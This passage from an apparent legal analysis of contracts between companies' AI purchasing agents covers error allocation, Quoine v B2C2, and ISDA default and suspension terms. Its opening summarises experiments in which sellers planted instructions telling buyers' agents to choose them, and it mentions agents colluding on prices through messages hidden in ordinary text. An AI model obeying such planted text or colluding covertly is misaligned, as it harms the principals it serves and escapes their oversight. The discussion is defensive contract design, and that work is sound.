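In some runs, the businesses also invented awards and reviews, tried to scare customers away from competitors' food, or planted instructions in their descriptions telling customers' agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed mainly against the most aggressive planted text. Stronger models did better, but the researchers did not adapt their attacks, and a real fraudster would keep trying new ones. A contract could have each company promise that what its systems send about price, stock and quality is true and contains no instructions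 aimed at the other's agent, and let the other cancel any deal that followed from a breach. This would protect Northway only if it could find and sue the other party.

Collusion between suppliers is the problem that a contract between two companies can do least about. Bansal and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which pairs of agents colluded, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents could coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text. If Calder's agent and a rival's colluded to keep prices high, Northway would see only two similar quotes, and the rival would not be a party to the master agreement. Northway could limit how much Calder could overcharge by tying its prices to a published index, but the rival's conduct would be a matter for competition law.

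## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Northway's planners need 1,000 hours of overnight computing to draw up a winter timetable, and Calder sells computing hours in bulk at $2 each. Northway's agent orders 10,000 hours. The companies have set a $25,000 limit on large bookings made with this agent's key, so Calder's server accepts the $20,000 order. Calder also pays a data centre a non-refundable $3,000 to hold the extra capacity. Eight minutes later, a planner sees the bill and tells Calder that the order is a mistake.

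Under UETA and the Model Law, the order is Northway's because Northway used the agent that sent it. Northway may still be able to get out of the deal, but then one of the companies has to bear the $3,000.

### Six ways to the same order

The planner may have typed 10,000 by accident. Or the planner may have asked for "1,000 hours for the ten depots", meaning the total, and the agent misread this as 1,000 hours each. A malfunction in the software that formats orders could have added a zero. A weather service could have reported ten times the actual number of closed roads, so that the agent worked correctly from bad data. An outsider could have planted a false warning of a computing shortage in a page the agent read. Or Calder could have falsely stated in its quote to buyers' agents that the $2 price applied only to orders of 10,000 hours or more.

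Calder receives the same message with the same valid key in all six cases. Only Northway's records can distinguish the first five, and Northway has an interest in how people read them. A rule that excuses only some of these errors therefore depends on evidence from the company that wants to be excused. For manipulation by Calder, both companies hold the message containing the false statement.

### What the statutes cover

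Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in electronic records that pass between the parties. Its most generous paragraph lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It applies only if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the individual reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning whatever arrived, and has not benefited from it. If the planner had typed the extra zero into a Calder's ordering page with no confirmation screen, the paragraph might have applied, since it is not limited to consumers.

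But Northway's agent placed the order. In its official comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and excludes it from this paragraph.

Another paragraph of section 10 is more useful when both companies use agents. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The master agreement might require Calder's server to repeat back any unusually large order and wait for a second signed message. If Calder skipped this step, Northway could cancel. If Calder repeated the order back and Northway's software confirmed it without making the required check, Northway could not cancel under this paragraph.

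The comment limits section 10 to errors in transmission, although it treats sending a mistyped number as one. An agent's misreading of its own planner may not qualify, so the agreement should state that the procedure covers every kind of error.

Section 10 leaves all other errors to the parties' contract and the law of mistake, and the parties cannot vary that rule. Northway and Calder can still write a clause on errors, because the American law of mistake lets a contract put the risk of a mistake on one party. Without such a clause, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* would require Northway to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material effect. Northway would also have to show either that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, or that Calder caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

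Article 14 of the UN Convention is narrower than section 10. It covers only a natural person's input error in a message to another party's automated system, and it lets that person, or the company they were acting for, withdraw the part containing the error. According to UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006), the drafters rejected a right to correct the message, partly because the other side might then have had to keep its original offer open. They left machines' errors to national law, since the right answer might depend on how much control a company had over its software. According to the same note, the receiver can rely on a mistaken message until notice of the error arrives. That helps Calder justify its reservation, but article 14 gives it no right to recover the $3,000.

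Article 8 of the Model Law is the only international rule written for an order like this one. Legislatures can choose whether to adopt it, and parties can agree otherwise. Under the article, Calder could not rely on the order if Northway could not reasonably have expected it and Calder knew, or ought to have known, that Northway did not expect it. UNCITRAL's guide applies the article to programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as to systems that work as designed but still produce something strange.

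Northway might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because $2 is the normal price and a growing customer may well need 10,000 hours. If Northway succeeded, the article would not address the $3,000. Its success would also mean that Calder should have noticed the problem before spending the money.

Virginia and Maryland are the only states that enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for deals in software and data. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court may grant "appropriate relief" if what they did resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". A court could cancel the order and make Northway pay the $3,000, or do neither, so the provision gives the companies little help in planning. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer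 defenses* (2000) sets out precise conditions for escaping an error, but only for consumers. UCITA may apply to Calder's computing, since the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) covers contracts for electronic access to another person's information processing system, but it would not apply to space on a Northway van.

### When nobody knew about the mistake

Courts in common-law countries often ask whether the other side knew about a mistake, a test that is hard to apply when no person on the other side saw the deal. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program stopped working properly, leaving fewer orders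 on the market. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director had programmed the firm's software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if the market emptied, so that the software would always have a price to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

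Quoine had stated on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. The contract they had accepted described a completed order as irreversible. An error clause therefore belongs in the agreement the parties sign.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void for mistake, but four of the five judges disagreed. The customers had been wrong about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract, and even if that mistake counted, B2C2 had not known of it. The majority held that when a contract is made by deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. The court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should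 have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to profit from that. B2C2's director had set the price mainly to protect the firm. His knowledge would also have counted if he had later learned of the fault and left the software running to exploit it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have cancelled the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and an email that B2C2's director sent the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown" seemed to make the answer plain. The majority thought this test would let the court review the terms after the trade, a check that both sides had given up when they chose to trade by algorithm.

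Northway is better placed than Quoine's customers in one respect, because quantity is a term of the contract. But Calder's programmers set the server to sell hours at the list price to anyone with a valid key, and did not aim to profit from mistakes, so Northway would probably lose under the majority's test. It could also lose under Mance's, because an order ten times too large at the usual price looks much less like a breakdown than a price 250 times too high. However, the majority reasoned about programs that, unlike AI agents, do exactly what their programmers wrote, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence.

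### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The European Law Institute's draft would let Northway and Calder settle all this by contract. Its fourth term makes each party bear the legal effects of what its eligible system does, and offers four exceptions for unexpected outcomes. The draft gives three alternative definitions of that phrase because, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain, the law has no common understanding of it. A broad reading includes every malfunction, defect and outside interference, while the narrowest includes only surprises that come from a system's capacity to learn.

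Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits or purposes that the contract sets for the system. The 10,000-hour order is for computing and costs less than $25,000, so it is not unexpected and Northway has to pay. Both companies can apply this test using documents they already have, but it adds little because Calder's server should have refused an order outside the limits anyway.

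The second depends on what the parties could reasonably expect in the particular case, given the nature of the system and its permitted purposes. Northway would point out that it had never bought more than 1,500 hours at once. Calder could reply that language models are known to make mistakes, and that researchers have counted cases of agents selling the same goods twice, so a reasonable company should expect an occasional wild order. An arbitrator might accept either argument.

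The third compares the outcome with the settings and objectives that the user gave the system. If the planner asked for 1,000 hours and the agent misread the request, the outcome is unexpected. If the planner typed 10,000, the agent followed its instructions, and Northway is bound. This comes closest to what people usually mean by a machine's mistake. But Calder cannot see Northway's settings, and a dishonest company could claim afterwards that it had asked for less.

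### Four exceptions and a fifth

Even with a good definition, the parties must still decide what happens when it applies. Assuming the order counts as unexpected, the table compares the draft's four options with a fifth rule, under which Northway can undo the deal but must reimburse Calder's wasted costs.

| Rule | Northway gives notice after eight minutes | Northway says nothing for a month |
|---|---|---|
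| Option A: an unexpected outcome does not bind the user | No deal; Calder loses $3,000 | Still no deal, although Calder has held the capacity all month |
| Option B: the user may object promptly, and the parties then review the order | Northway owes $20,000 unless Calder agrees to release it | Northway owes $20,000 |
| Option C: the user is not bound and must give prompt notice, but may choose to accept the deal | No deal; Calder loses $3,000 | Unclear |
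| Option D: as C, but the user is bound if notice is late | No deal; Calder loses $3,000 | Northway owes $20,000 |
| Fifth rule: as D, but the user pays the other side's wasted cost | No deal; Northway pays Calder $3,000 | Northway owes $20,000 |

Option A is the simplest, but it is the worst for Calder, which could provide all 10,000 hours and only then learn that it had no contract. Option B works without a definition, but gives Northway little more than a right to ask. Calder might release Northway for $3,000 or hold out for $10,000. Option C requires a notice, but the draft does not specify what happens if the notice isn't sent. Option D closes that gap and is the best of the four.

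None of the four options settles who pays the $3,000. A company must cover the other's losses under the draft only if it used an ineligible system. Calder might also have a claim if Northway had set its agent's limits wrongly, since that would breach the first term. If the settings were right and Northway's agent misread an email, Calder would have to bear the loss.

Under the fifth rule, Northway pays $3,000, then buys the 1,000 hours it wanted for $2,000. If it had to keep the order, it would pay $20,000 and have 9,000 extra hours to resell or waste. Calder ends up where it was before the order arrived. It loses the profit on the extra hours, but it would not have earned that profit without the mistake.

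German law has worked much like this since 1900. Under sections 119 to 122 of the Civil Code, a person who makes a declaration by mistake can cancel it if they act without undue delay, but must cover the other side's losses from relying on it. The payment cannot exceed what the deal would have been worth to the other side, and nothing is due if that side should have noticed the mistake. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an online shop to cancel a sale after a software fault changed a laptop's price from €2,650 to €245.

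### How exchanges and banks undo mistakes

Financial markets have long dealt with machine errors, but their early rules left too much to judgment. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges afterwards cancelled trades at prices that differed by 60% or more from those just before the crash. They chose that figure after the event, so traders could not have known in advance that a purchase at 59% below the earlier price would stand and one at 61% below would be cancelled.

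Later that year the exchanges set the percentages in advance. For an error in a single stock during normal hours, they could cancel a trade at least 10% away from the reference price if the share cost up to $25, 5% if it cost up to $50, and 3% above that. A trader usually had 30 minutes to ask for a review. Exchanges now rely mostly on moving price bands to prevent such trades during the day, and the percentages matter mainly outside normal hours.

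Futures exchanges have gone further and decided who pays. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* requires them to be able to cancel trades caused by faults in their platforms or errors in customers' orders, under public standards. CME, the largest exchange, sets a "non-reviewable range" around each product's market price. A trade inside the range stands, even if it was a mistake. CME may cancel a trade outside the range or adjust its price, and whoever entered the mistaken order must pay the losses others actually suffered as a result.

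CME's rule once capped that payment at $500,000. CME Group's *Trade Cancellations and Price Adjustments on CME Globex* explains that the exchange removed the cap because the other traders' losses had no limit. Those traders must take reasonable steps to keep their losses down. Under the same condition, Calder would have to try to resell the capacity, and if it sold part of it for $1,200, Northway would owe only the remaining $1,800.

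CME Group's *SER 5814*, a notice to traders, added a rule that nobody may claim losses from an error trade inside the range of ordinary prices, where trades are supposed to be final. Without that rule, a trader who made a mistake within that range could take the other side to arbitration.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has enacted, governs large electronic transfers and divides the loss from a mistaken payment according to who skipped an error check. Suppose a customer tells its bank to send $200,000 instead of $20,000. If the two had agreed on a procedure to detect errors, the customer followed it, and the bank would have caught the error by doing the same, the customer does not have to pay the extra $180,000, and the bank has to recover it from the recipient. If the bank did nothing wrong, the customer bears the loss unless the recipient returns the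 money.

A customer that receives the bank's confirmation must check it with ordinary care and report any error within a reasonable time, 90 days at most. If it doesn't, it owes the bank for any resulting loss, up to the amount of the order. As under the fifth rule, the customer pays the bank's loss and expenses if the bank agrees to cancel a transfer it has already accepted, unless they have agreed otherwise.

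Article 4A does not settle whether the recipient can keep the money. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. Staff filled in a payment screen wrongly, three people approved the payment, and the bank sent almost $900 million of its own money, about the whole outstanding loan. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million.

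In February 2021 a federal judge in New York let a group of Revlon's lenders keep money that Citibank had sent them by mistake. He applied a rule that protects a creditor if it is owed the money and has no notice of the mistake when it is paid. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022, because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made enquiries. By then loan agreements had begun to include erroneous-payment clauses. These require a lender to return the money within a few days of receiving a notice of error, whatever it knew when the money arrived, and to give up the defence that the judge had accepted.

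Northway and Calder need the same clause for payments. If Northway's agent pays $1,900 on a $190 bill, Calder should return the extra $1,710 once notified. Calder gave nothing in exchange for the extra money, so it has no wasted cost to claim, unlike a company that has reserved capacity for a mistaken order.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person will then take the precautions worth taking. The official comment on section 10 of UETA gives a similar reason for placing the loss on the party "in the best position to have avoided the change or error". The argument gives these results for the $3,000.

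| Kind of error | Cheapest precaution | Who should bear the $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | Northway's software asks the planner to confirm the total | Northway |
| Misreading | Separate code compares the order with the request | Northway |
| Malfunction | Northway tests the software or makes its vendor do so | Northway, which may have a claim against its vendor |
| Bad data | Whoever chose the source checks it against another | Northway, or both equally if the agreement named the source |
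| Manipulation by an outsider | The company whose system carried the false text guards it | Northway if its agent read the text elsewhere; Calder if a hacker altered Calder's catalogue |
| Manipulation by Calder | Calder sends accurate quotes | Calder, which should also pay Northway's losses |

Northway bears the cost in most of these cases, so the companies do not have to identify the cause of every mistake. The agreement can require the company whose agent placed the order to pay unless it proves that the other company's system supplied the false information or that the other company skipped an agreed check. Both exceptions depend on messages that passed between the two servers, which are much better evidence than one company's account of what its planner meant.

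Northway would be more careful if it had to pay the full $20,000, but the mistake wasted only $3,000. The other $17,000 would mostly pay for computing that Calder could have sold to somebody else. A company that has to pay several times the harm it caused will spend too much on checks, or keep people approving orders that an agent could safely place.

The stronger objection is that full repayment would make Calder careless. If Northway always covers wasted costs, Calder has no reason to prefer a refundable reservation at $3,200 to a non-refundable one at $3,000, or to wait ten seconds before buying either. Calder can also see that the order is far larger than any before it, which Northway's agent may have missed. Comparing each order with past ones would take a few lines of code and serve all of Calder's customers.

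The agreement can therefore require Calder's server to repeat back any order of unusual size and wait for a second signed message before it spends anything. Calder bears the $3,000 if it buys capacity without waiting, and Northway bears it if its system confirms the mistaken order. This gives each company a reason to do the checks it can do easily.

The second message adds little protection if the model that made the mistake also sends the confirmation. The agreement should require Northway to use separate code that compares the order with the planner's original request. That code would catch a misreading or an added zero but not a wrong number typed by the planner, so Northway might prefer to send orders above a certain value to a person for review.

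### A free option to cancel

A company could use a right to cancel for error even when it has made no error. If Northway can withdraw an order for 10,000 hours at $2.00 each at any time in the next day, it can wait to see how the price moves. In this example, the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 40 cents over the day. If it rises to $2.40, Northway keeps hours worth $24,000 for $20,000. If it falls to $1.60, Northway falsely reports a mistake, buys the same hours for $16,000 and saves $4,000. Since the price falls half the time, the right to cancel is worth $2,000 to Northway on average, and Calder loses the same amount. To cover that loss, Calder would have to charge all its customers, including honest ones, about 20 cents more per hour.

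Financial traders call a right to withdraw like this an option, and normally charge for it. Article 14's drafters wrote that withdrawal was not "a blank opportunity for parties to repudiate disadvantageous transactions", and denied it to anyone who had already benefited from the goods or services.

Option C in the European draft nearly gives the user a free option, because the user may either reject an unexpected deal or accept it. The requirement of "prompt" notice limits the user's time to choose, but the draft does not define "prompt". The risk is greatest under the definition that relies on the user's own settings, because Northway would be the company that wanted to cancel and would also hold the evidence.

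A short, fixed notice period removes most of the value of the right to cancel an order. Price changes tend to grow with the square root of time, so a market that moves 40 cents in a day typically moves about a twelfth as far, or 3.3 cents, in ten minutes, which is 1/144 of a day. With a ten-minute limit, the right to cancel is worth about $167 instead of $2,000. CME gives traders eight minutes to ask for a review. Ten minutes would be too short for a person who is asleep, but software can watch for unusual orders and send the notice.

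Making Northway pay the wasted cost also reduces the option's value. With a full day to decide and $3,000 to pay, Northway would gain only $1,000 by cancelling after a 40-cent fall. With ten minutes to decide, it would pay $3,000 to save about $333. Northway would owe nothing if Calder had not yet spent any money, so the agreement also needs the short notice period.

Companies can prevent most of these disputes by agreeing on a fixed price band. They choose a reference price, such as the price list, and any order within, say, 20% of it is final, whatever caused it. An order at $12 an hour instead of $2 is outside the band, so the buyer can cancel it within ten minutes without proving what went wrong. The band is based on the reference price at the moment of the order, so the buyer can't cancel because the market fell later.

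A price band would not help with the 10,000 hours, because Northway's agent ordered the wrong quantity at the right price. Northway and Calder need a second band for quantity, such as up to five times the largest order from the same key in the past 30 days. If Northway's largest order was 1,500 hours, an order for up to 7,500 would be final and an order for 10,000 would not. The limit is arbitrary, and a mistaken order for 7,400 hours would still cost Northway $14,800 unless its own checks stopped it. But both companies would know whether an order was final as soon as the servers exchanged it.

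An order below $50 could always stand, because a $1.90 order is not worth an hour's dispute. But an agent caught in a loop might place 5,000 orders of $1.90 before anyone noticed, for a total of $9,500, and each order would fall within both bands. The quantity band should therefore also apply to the total ordered with one key in an hour, and the ten minutes should start from the order that takes the total over the band.

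Northway could still misuse the bands by placing huge orders during every storm to hold Calder's capacity and then cancelling whatever it did not need. It would have to pay Calder's wasted costs each time, but not for the customers Calder had turned away. The agreement could allow three cancellations a quarter on these terms and let Calder refuse any more.

The companies also have to decide whether to cap the payment. CME sets no cap, while article 4A limits the cost of a late report to the amount of the order. Article 4A's limit suits Northway and Calder better, because a company that cancels a $20,000 order should never owe more than if it had kept it. Proving wasted costs is slow, so they could agree on a fixed charge instead, such as 15% of the order's price, which would be $3,000 here. American courts enforce an agreed charge if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, so the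 companies should base the percentage on what Calder's reservations usually cost and record how they calculated it.

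## Default, suspension and termination

When Northway cancels a mistaken order, it pays Calder's wasted costs and the two companies carry on trading. But if Northway stops paying its bills, Calder will want to stop supplying it, and perhaps to end every deal still open. ISDA's master agreement is the best model for default, suspension and termination clauses because courts have tested it in several large bankruptcies. However, its drafters had in mind trades that last for years, between offices that close at weekends.

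### Eight events of default

ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002) lists eight events of default, any of which lets the other party end every transaction. The parties can add other events in the schedule.

| Event of default | What triggers it | Example for Northway |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to pay or deliver | A party misses a payment or delivery and does not put it right by the first business day after notice | It does not pay Calder's bill |
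| Breach or repudiation | A party breaks another promise and does not put it right within 30 days of notice, or denies that the contract is valid | It never sends Calder the security reports it promised |
| Credit support default | A guarantee or other security fails | Its parent company withdraws a guarantee |
| Misrepresentation | A statement of fact proves materially wrong | It misstated its agent's spending limit |
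| Default under specified transaction | A party defaults on certain other deals with the same partner | It defaults on servers it leases from Calder separately |
| Cross-default | A party defaults on money it borrowed elsewhere, above a threshold | It misses repayments on a bank loan |
| Bankruptcy | A party becomes insolvent or enters insolvency proceedings | It files for bankruptcy |
| Merger without assumption | A party merges, and the new company does not take on its obligations | A buyer takes over its lorries but not its contract with Calder |

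The ISDA Master Agreement has no grace period for misrepresentation, which is another reason for Northway and Calder to count their agents' false statements as a default only when the total loss is material.

Cross-default protects a party before it has lost any money itself. In an example from ISDA's guidelines, Bank A and Bank B set a threshold of $10 million. Bank B then misses repayments on two loans from other banks, of $6 million and $5 million. Together the loans exceed the threshold, so Bank A may be able to end all its transactions with Bank B, even if Bank B has always paid Bank A on time.

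Once a lender can demand early repayment, the whole loan counts under the form, not only the missed instalment. Only borrowed money counts, so Northway's unpaid fuel bills would not matter. Northway and Calder should keep that limit, because companies often withhold payment on trade bills during ordinary disputes.

### Deciding whether to terminate

An event of default gives the other party the right to end the transactions, which otherwise continue, by sending a notice that names a termination date up to 20 days ahead. If Northway pays before Calder sends the notice, Calder loses this right. Calder cannot withdraw the notice after sending it, and the transactions end on the chosen date even if Northway pays in the meantime. If an AI agent sent the notice by mistake, the companies could therefore undo its effect only by making a new agreement.

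ISDA advises developers to preserve the choice because the innocent party may have to pay when transactions end. ISDA also says that deciding whether an event of default has occurred is among the harder parts of a contract to automate. Calder's software can detect that a payment has not arrived, but it cannot easily determine whether a foreign court has opened insolvency proceedings against Northway.

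Ending "all outstanding transactions" has less effect when most transactions are short. If Northway places 700 orders an hour and each job runs for twelve minutes, only about 140 are running at any moment. Termination would matter more for the larger bookings and the unpaid bills. Calder would also want to stop taking new orders, so the master agreement needs a separate clause on when either company may refuse orders or demand payment in advance.

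### Suspending payment

Under section 2(a)(iii) of ISDA's form, a party need not pay or deliver while the other's event of default continues. The same applies to a "potential event of default", a failure that would become an event of default after notice or the passage of time. A party can therefore stop paying as soon as the other misses a payment, without waiting for the grace period to end. The defaulting party must still pay what it owes. If it cures the default, the suspended payments become due, with interest.

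The form sets no limit on how long a party can suspend payment. This mattered after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. In *Lomas v Firth Rixson*, four companies had interest-rate swaps with Lehman's London arm, which are contracts to exchange payments calculated at different interest rates. Rates had moved against the companies, so they would have had to pay Lehman if they had terminated. They neither terminated nor paid. Lehman's administrators, who were running the insolvent firm, argued that a company could suspend payment only for a reasonable time.

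The English Court of Appeal rejected that argument in April 2012. According to ISDA (2012), which intervened in the case, the court held that suspension could last indefinitely and, overruling the trial judge, that the debt survived the swap's final payment date. Lehman's London arm later proved solvent, and its administrators planned to hand it back to its directors. As Clifford Chance's *Surviving insolvency* (2022) explains, the High Court decided in 2022 that the default would end with the administration, and that the payments would then fall due even though the swaps would have expired in 2010. DLA Piper (2022) puts the sum Firth Rixson had withheld at about $64 million.

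A New York bankruptcy court took a different view of the same clause. Ellenberg (2009), in *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Holds ISDA Swap Counterparty in Violation of Automatic Stay*, describes how the company Metavante stopped paying a Lehman subsidiary in October 2008 and bought a replacement swap elsewhere. It did not terminate the original swap, because it would then have owed a large sum. In September 2009 Judge James Peck held that withholding payment breached the automatic stay, the rule that stops creditors from taking or holding a bankrupt company's property. American law lets parties to swaps terminate and net their debts despite the stay, but the judge held that this exemption did not cover withholding payment. He ordered Metavante to pay more than $6 million, including interest, and held that after twelve months it had lost its right to terminate.

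The English judges interpreted the contract and found that it did not violate English insolvency law, while Peck applied a bankruptcy statute that overrides contracts. A company that chose English law for its master agreement would therefore still face the same risk as Metavante if its partner filed for bankruptcy in the United States.

Regulators disliked indefinite suspension because it could delay the winding-up of a failed bank. The UK Treasury pressed ISDA to act in 2009, and GlobalCapital's *ISDA Preps Master Agreement Amendments* reported that ISDA was considering a limit of 90 or 180 days. In 2014 ISDA published an amendment that any two parties can adopt. Under the amendment, the defaulting party starts a waiting period by sending a notice. Mondaq's *ISDA Publishes Section 2(a)(iii) Form Of Amendment* explains that when the period ends, the other party can no longer withhold payment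 because of the default, and must perform with interest if it has not terminated. ISDA's wording suggests 90 days, the longest period the UK's financial regulator expected to see, according to Mondaq's *Put your money where your mouth is*. Contracts between parties that have not adopted the amendment still have no limit on suspension.

Northway and Calder need a much shorter limit because they settle their bills monthly. Ten business days would give Calder time to find out what had gone wrong, after which it should have to pay or terminate. The suspension should cover no more than the overdue sum, and it should not stop a delivery that has begun, because that could leave Calder's drives stranded in transit during a billing dispute.

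Bankruptcy law would protect Calder less than it protected Lehman's swap partners. The American exemption covers swaps and certain other financial contracts, but generally not ordinary purchases of freight and computing. A clause that ends an ordinary contract because a company has filed for bankruptcy usually has no effect in the United States, and English law has restricted suppliers in a similar way since 2020. Calder would do better to act on missed payments before any filing, and to keep Northway's credit small by settling daily instead of monthly.

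### What one business day means

The 1992 ISDA Master Agreement gave a party three business days after notice to make a missed payment, and the 2002 version shortened this to one. GlobalCapital's *Preview Of The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement* called this a "fundamental change in philosophy" that brought the form closer to loan agreements.

A grace period of one business day can still last several calendar days. In an example from ISDA's guidelines, Bank B misses a payment on Monday and Bank A gives notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a public holiday where Bank B is based, so the grace period runs on Thursday and the event of default occurs on Friday. For Northway and Calder, suppose a payment fails on a Friday and Calder's notice arrives at 6 p.m., after business hours. The notice takes effect on Monday, and Northway has until the end of Tuesday to pay. That is 102 hours after the notice arrived,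 and in that time the agents have made about 142,000 more deals. If Calder had kept supplying on credit, Northway's bill would have grown by about $135,000.

Cutting the grace period to an hour would stop the bill growing, but Northway could then lose the whole relationship because a payment failed while its staff were asleep. The agreement should instead count only the termination period in business days, when people can read a notice and act on it. Software can retry a payment within minutes, and Calder can restrict Northway's credit within hours.

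Notices can be slow to arrive. ISDA's form doesn't allow a party to send a default or termination notice by email or electronic message. ISDA (2023) warned that even a delay from Friday afternoon to Monday morning could be costly on a single medium-sized portfolio. ISDA (2025) has since launched an online hub that delivers such notices at once. A year later, 179 entities from 71 groups had signed up, according to Mondo Visione. Northway and Calder could agree on an electronic address that staff watch at all hours, as long as it runs on a separate system from the agents' orders, so that an outage in the ordering system doesn't also block notices about it.

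### The $40 payment

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, Northway's agent tries to pay $40 for a batch of route calculations. The payment provider rejects it because Northway's authorisation has expired. Calder owes Northway $30,000 for a month of deliveries.

ISDA's form sets no minimum amount for a failure to pay. If Northway and Calder had copied it unchanged, Calder could withhold the whole $30,000 at once, and could end every transaction if nobody at Northway acted on a notice in time. A banker would telephone first, but software programmed to use every available right would not.

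Some supply contracts let the seller terminate after a set number of late payments, such as three in a year. A fixed limit like this doesn't work here either. If Northway pays for each order separately, it makes about 500,000 payments a month to Calder. If one in a thousand fails at the first attempt, 500 will fail each month, and the third failure will come after a little over four hours.

The companies could instead agree on steps that depend on how much is overdue and for how long. Northway buys about $1,300 of computing an hour, so $5,000 covers about four hours of purchases and $30,000 covers about a day.

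| Undisputed sum overdue | What Northway must do | What Calder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any sum, for up to 24 hours | Retry after one, five and thirty minutes and after two hours, then use a second payment provider | Charge interest |
| Any sum, for more than 24 hours | Have a named person look into it | Deduct the sum from its next payment to Northway |
| More than $5,000, for more than 24 hours | Pay in advance for new orders | Also withhold an equal sum from what it owes Northway |
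| More than $30,000, for three business days after notice | Pay before the third day ends | End all transactions |

The $40 would probably go through on a retry or through the second provider. If not, Calder would deduct it from the $30,000 and trading would continue. Every retry should carry the same payment reference so Calder's server can recognise duplicates. Without that reference, a delayed confirmation could lead Northway to pay the $40 several times.

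Northway could abuse these thresholds by always owing a little less than $30,000. Requiring it to pay in advance once it owes more than $5,000 would remove most of the benefit. The agreement could also give Calder a right to terminate after five incidents in 90 days, each of which left a payment overdue for more than 24 hours. It should count incidents instead of payments, because a single three-hour outage would stop about 2,100 payments worth around $4,000. Northway might also try to avoid default by disputing every bill, so a dispute should count only if Northway names the order and gives its reason before payment is due.

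### Hijacked agents, outages and other no-fault events

ISDA's form also lists termination events for cases where neither party is at fault. They are illegality, force majeure (an outside event, such as a natural disaster, that prevents a party from performing), two kinds of tax change, a merger that weakens a party's credit, and any other event the parties add. After an illegality or force majeure event, the parties may end only the transactions it affects. If one party ends some of those, the other may end the rest of them on the same day, so neither can keep only the deals that suit it.

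This second list suits most of the things that can go wrong with an AI agent. ISDA's guidelines advise parties to consider adding events for coding errors, viruses, cyber attacks and the insolvency of a platform. But under the 2002 form, an additional termination event affects all transactions, so a narrower event for agents has to state which transactions it covers, such as those placed with a particular key.

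Suppose an outsider takes control of one of Northway's agents. If this were an event of default, Calder could end every deal with Northway, including those that Northway's other agents had made properly. Calder only needs to stop dealing with the hijacked key and end the open orders placed with it. Northway may have been careless, but the clauses on stolen keys and mistakes already determine who pays for that. To give Northway a reason to act quickly, the agreement could make the hijack an event of default if Northway fails to block the key within four hours of a report to its emergency contact.

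A model developer may also withdraw the model that runs an agent. Force majeure would rarely apply, because a party must first make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem. Northway could usually switch to another model or have its staff place orders. If a government banned the model, illegality might apply. A planned withdrawal should not entitle either company to end existing deals unless nobody can perform them without the old agent. Otherwise the companies can treat the replacement like any other major software update.

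An outage at the agent's supplier is closer to force majeure. ISDA's form then delays payments and deliveries for up to eight business days before either party may terminate. Under the form, a missed payment is not a default while force majeure prevents payment, so a vendor's fault would not become Northway's default. Eight business days is too long for an agent that needs twelve minutes of processor time in a snowstorm. Small orders should lapse at once if Calder cannot fill them, so that Northway can buy elsewhere, but a booking for next month could wait a week.

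An agent usually loses its authority for routine reasons, such as expired credentials or a key replaced after staff leave. The revocation clause already determines which orders stand, so the companies should treat the loss as a termination event only if completing a deal requires a new key and Northway has not supplied one within, say, five business days.

### Automatic termination and chains

Under ISDA's form, a party must choose to terminate, with one exception. The parties can agree in the schedule that certain bankruptcy events will end all transactions automatically. If somebody files a bankruptcy petition, the transactions can end as of the moment just before the filing. This is meant to avoid insolvency laws that may block termination once proceedings have begun.

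The drawback of automatic termination is that it can end transactions without the other party knowing. If Northway filed at 5 p.m. on a Friday and Calder learned of it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agents would have made about 89,000 deals in between, and the companies would have to work out which terms governed them. Automatic termination also removes the choice that Firth Rixson used. Allen & Overy's *English Court of Appeal rules on key provisions* notes that the parties in that case had not selected automatic termination. Royal Bank of Canada and the note issuer PMF 2026-1 turned off both automatic termination and cross-default when they signed ISDA's form in June 2026. Northway and Calder should also leave automatic termination off, unless a lawyer in either company's home country advises that they need it.

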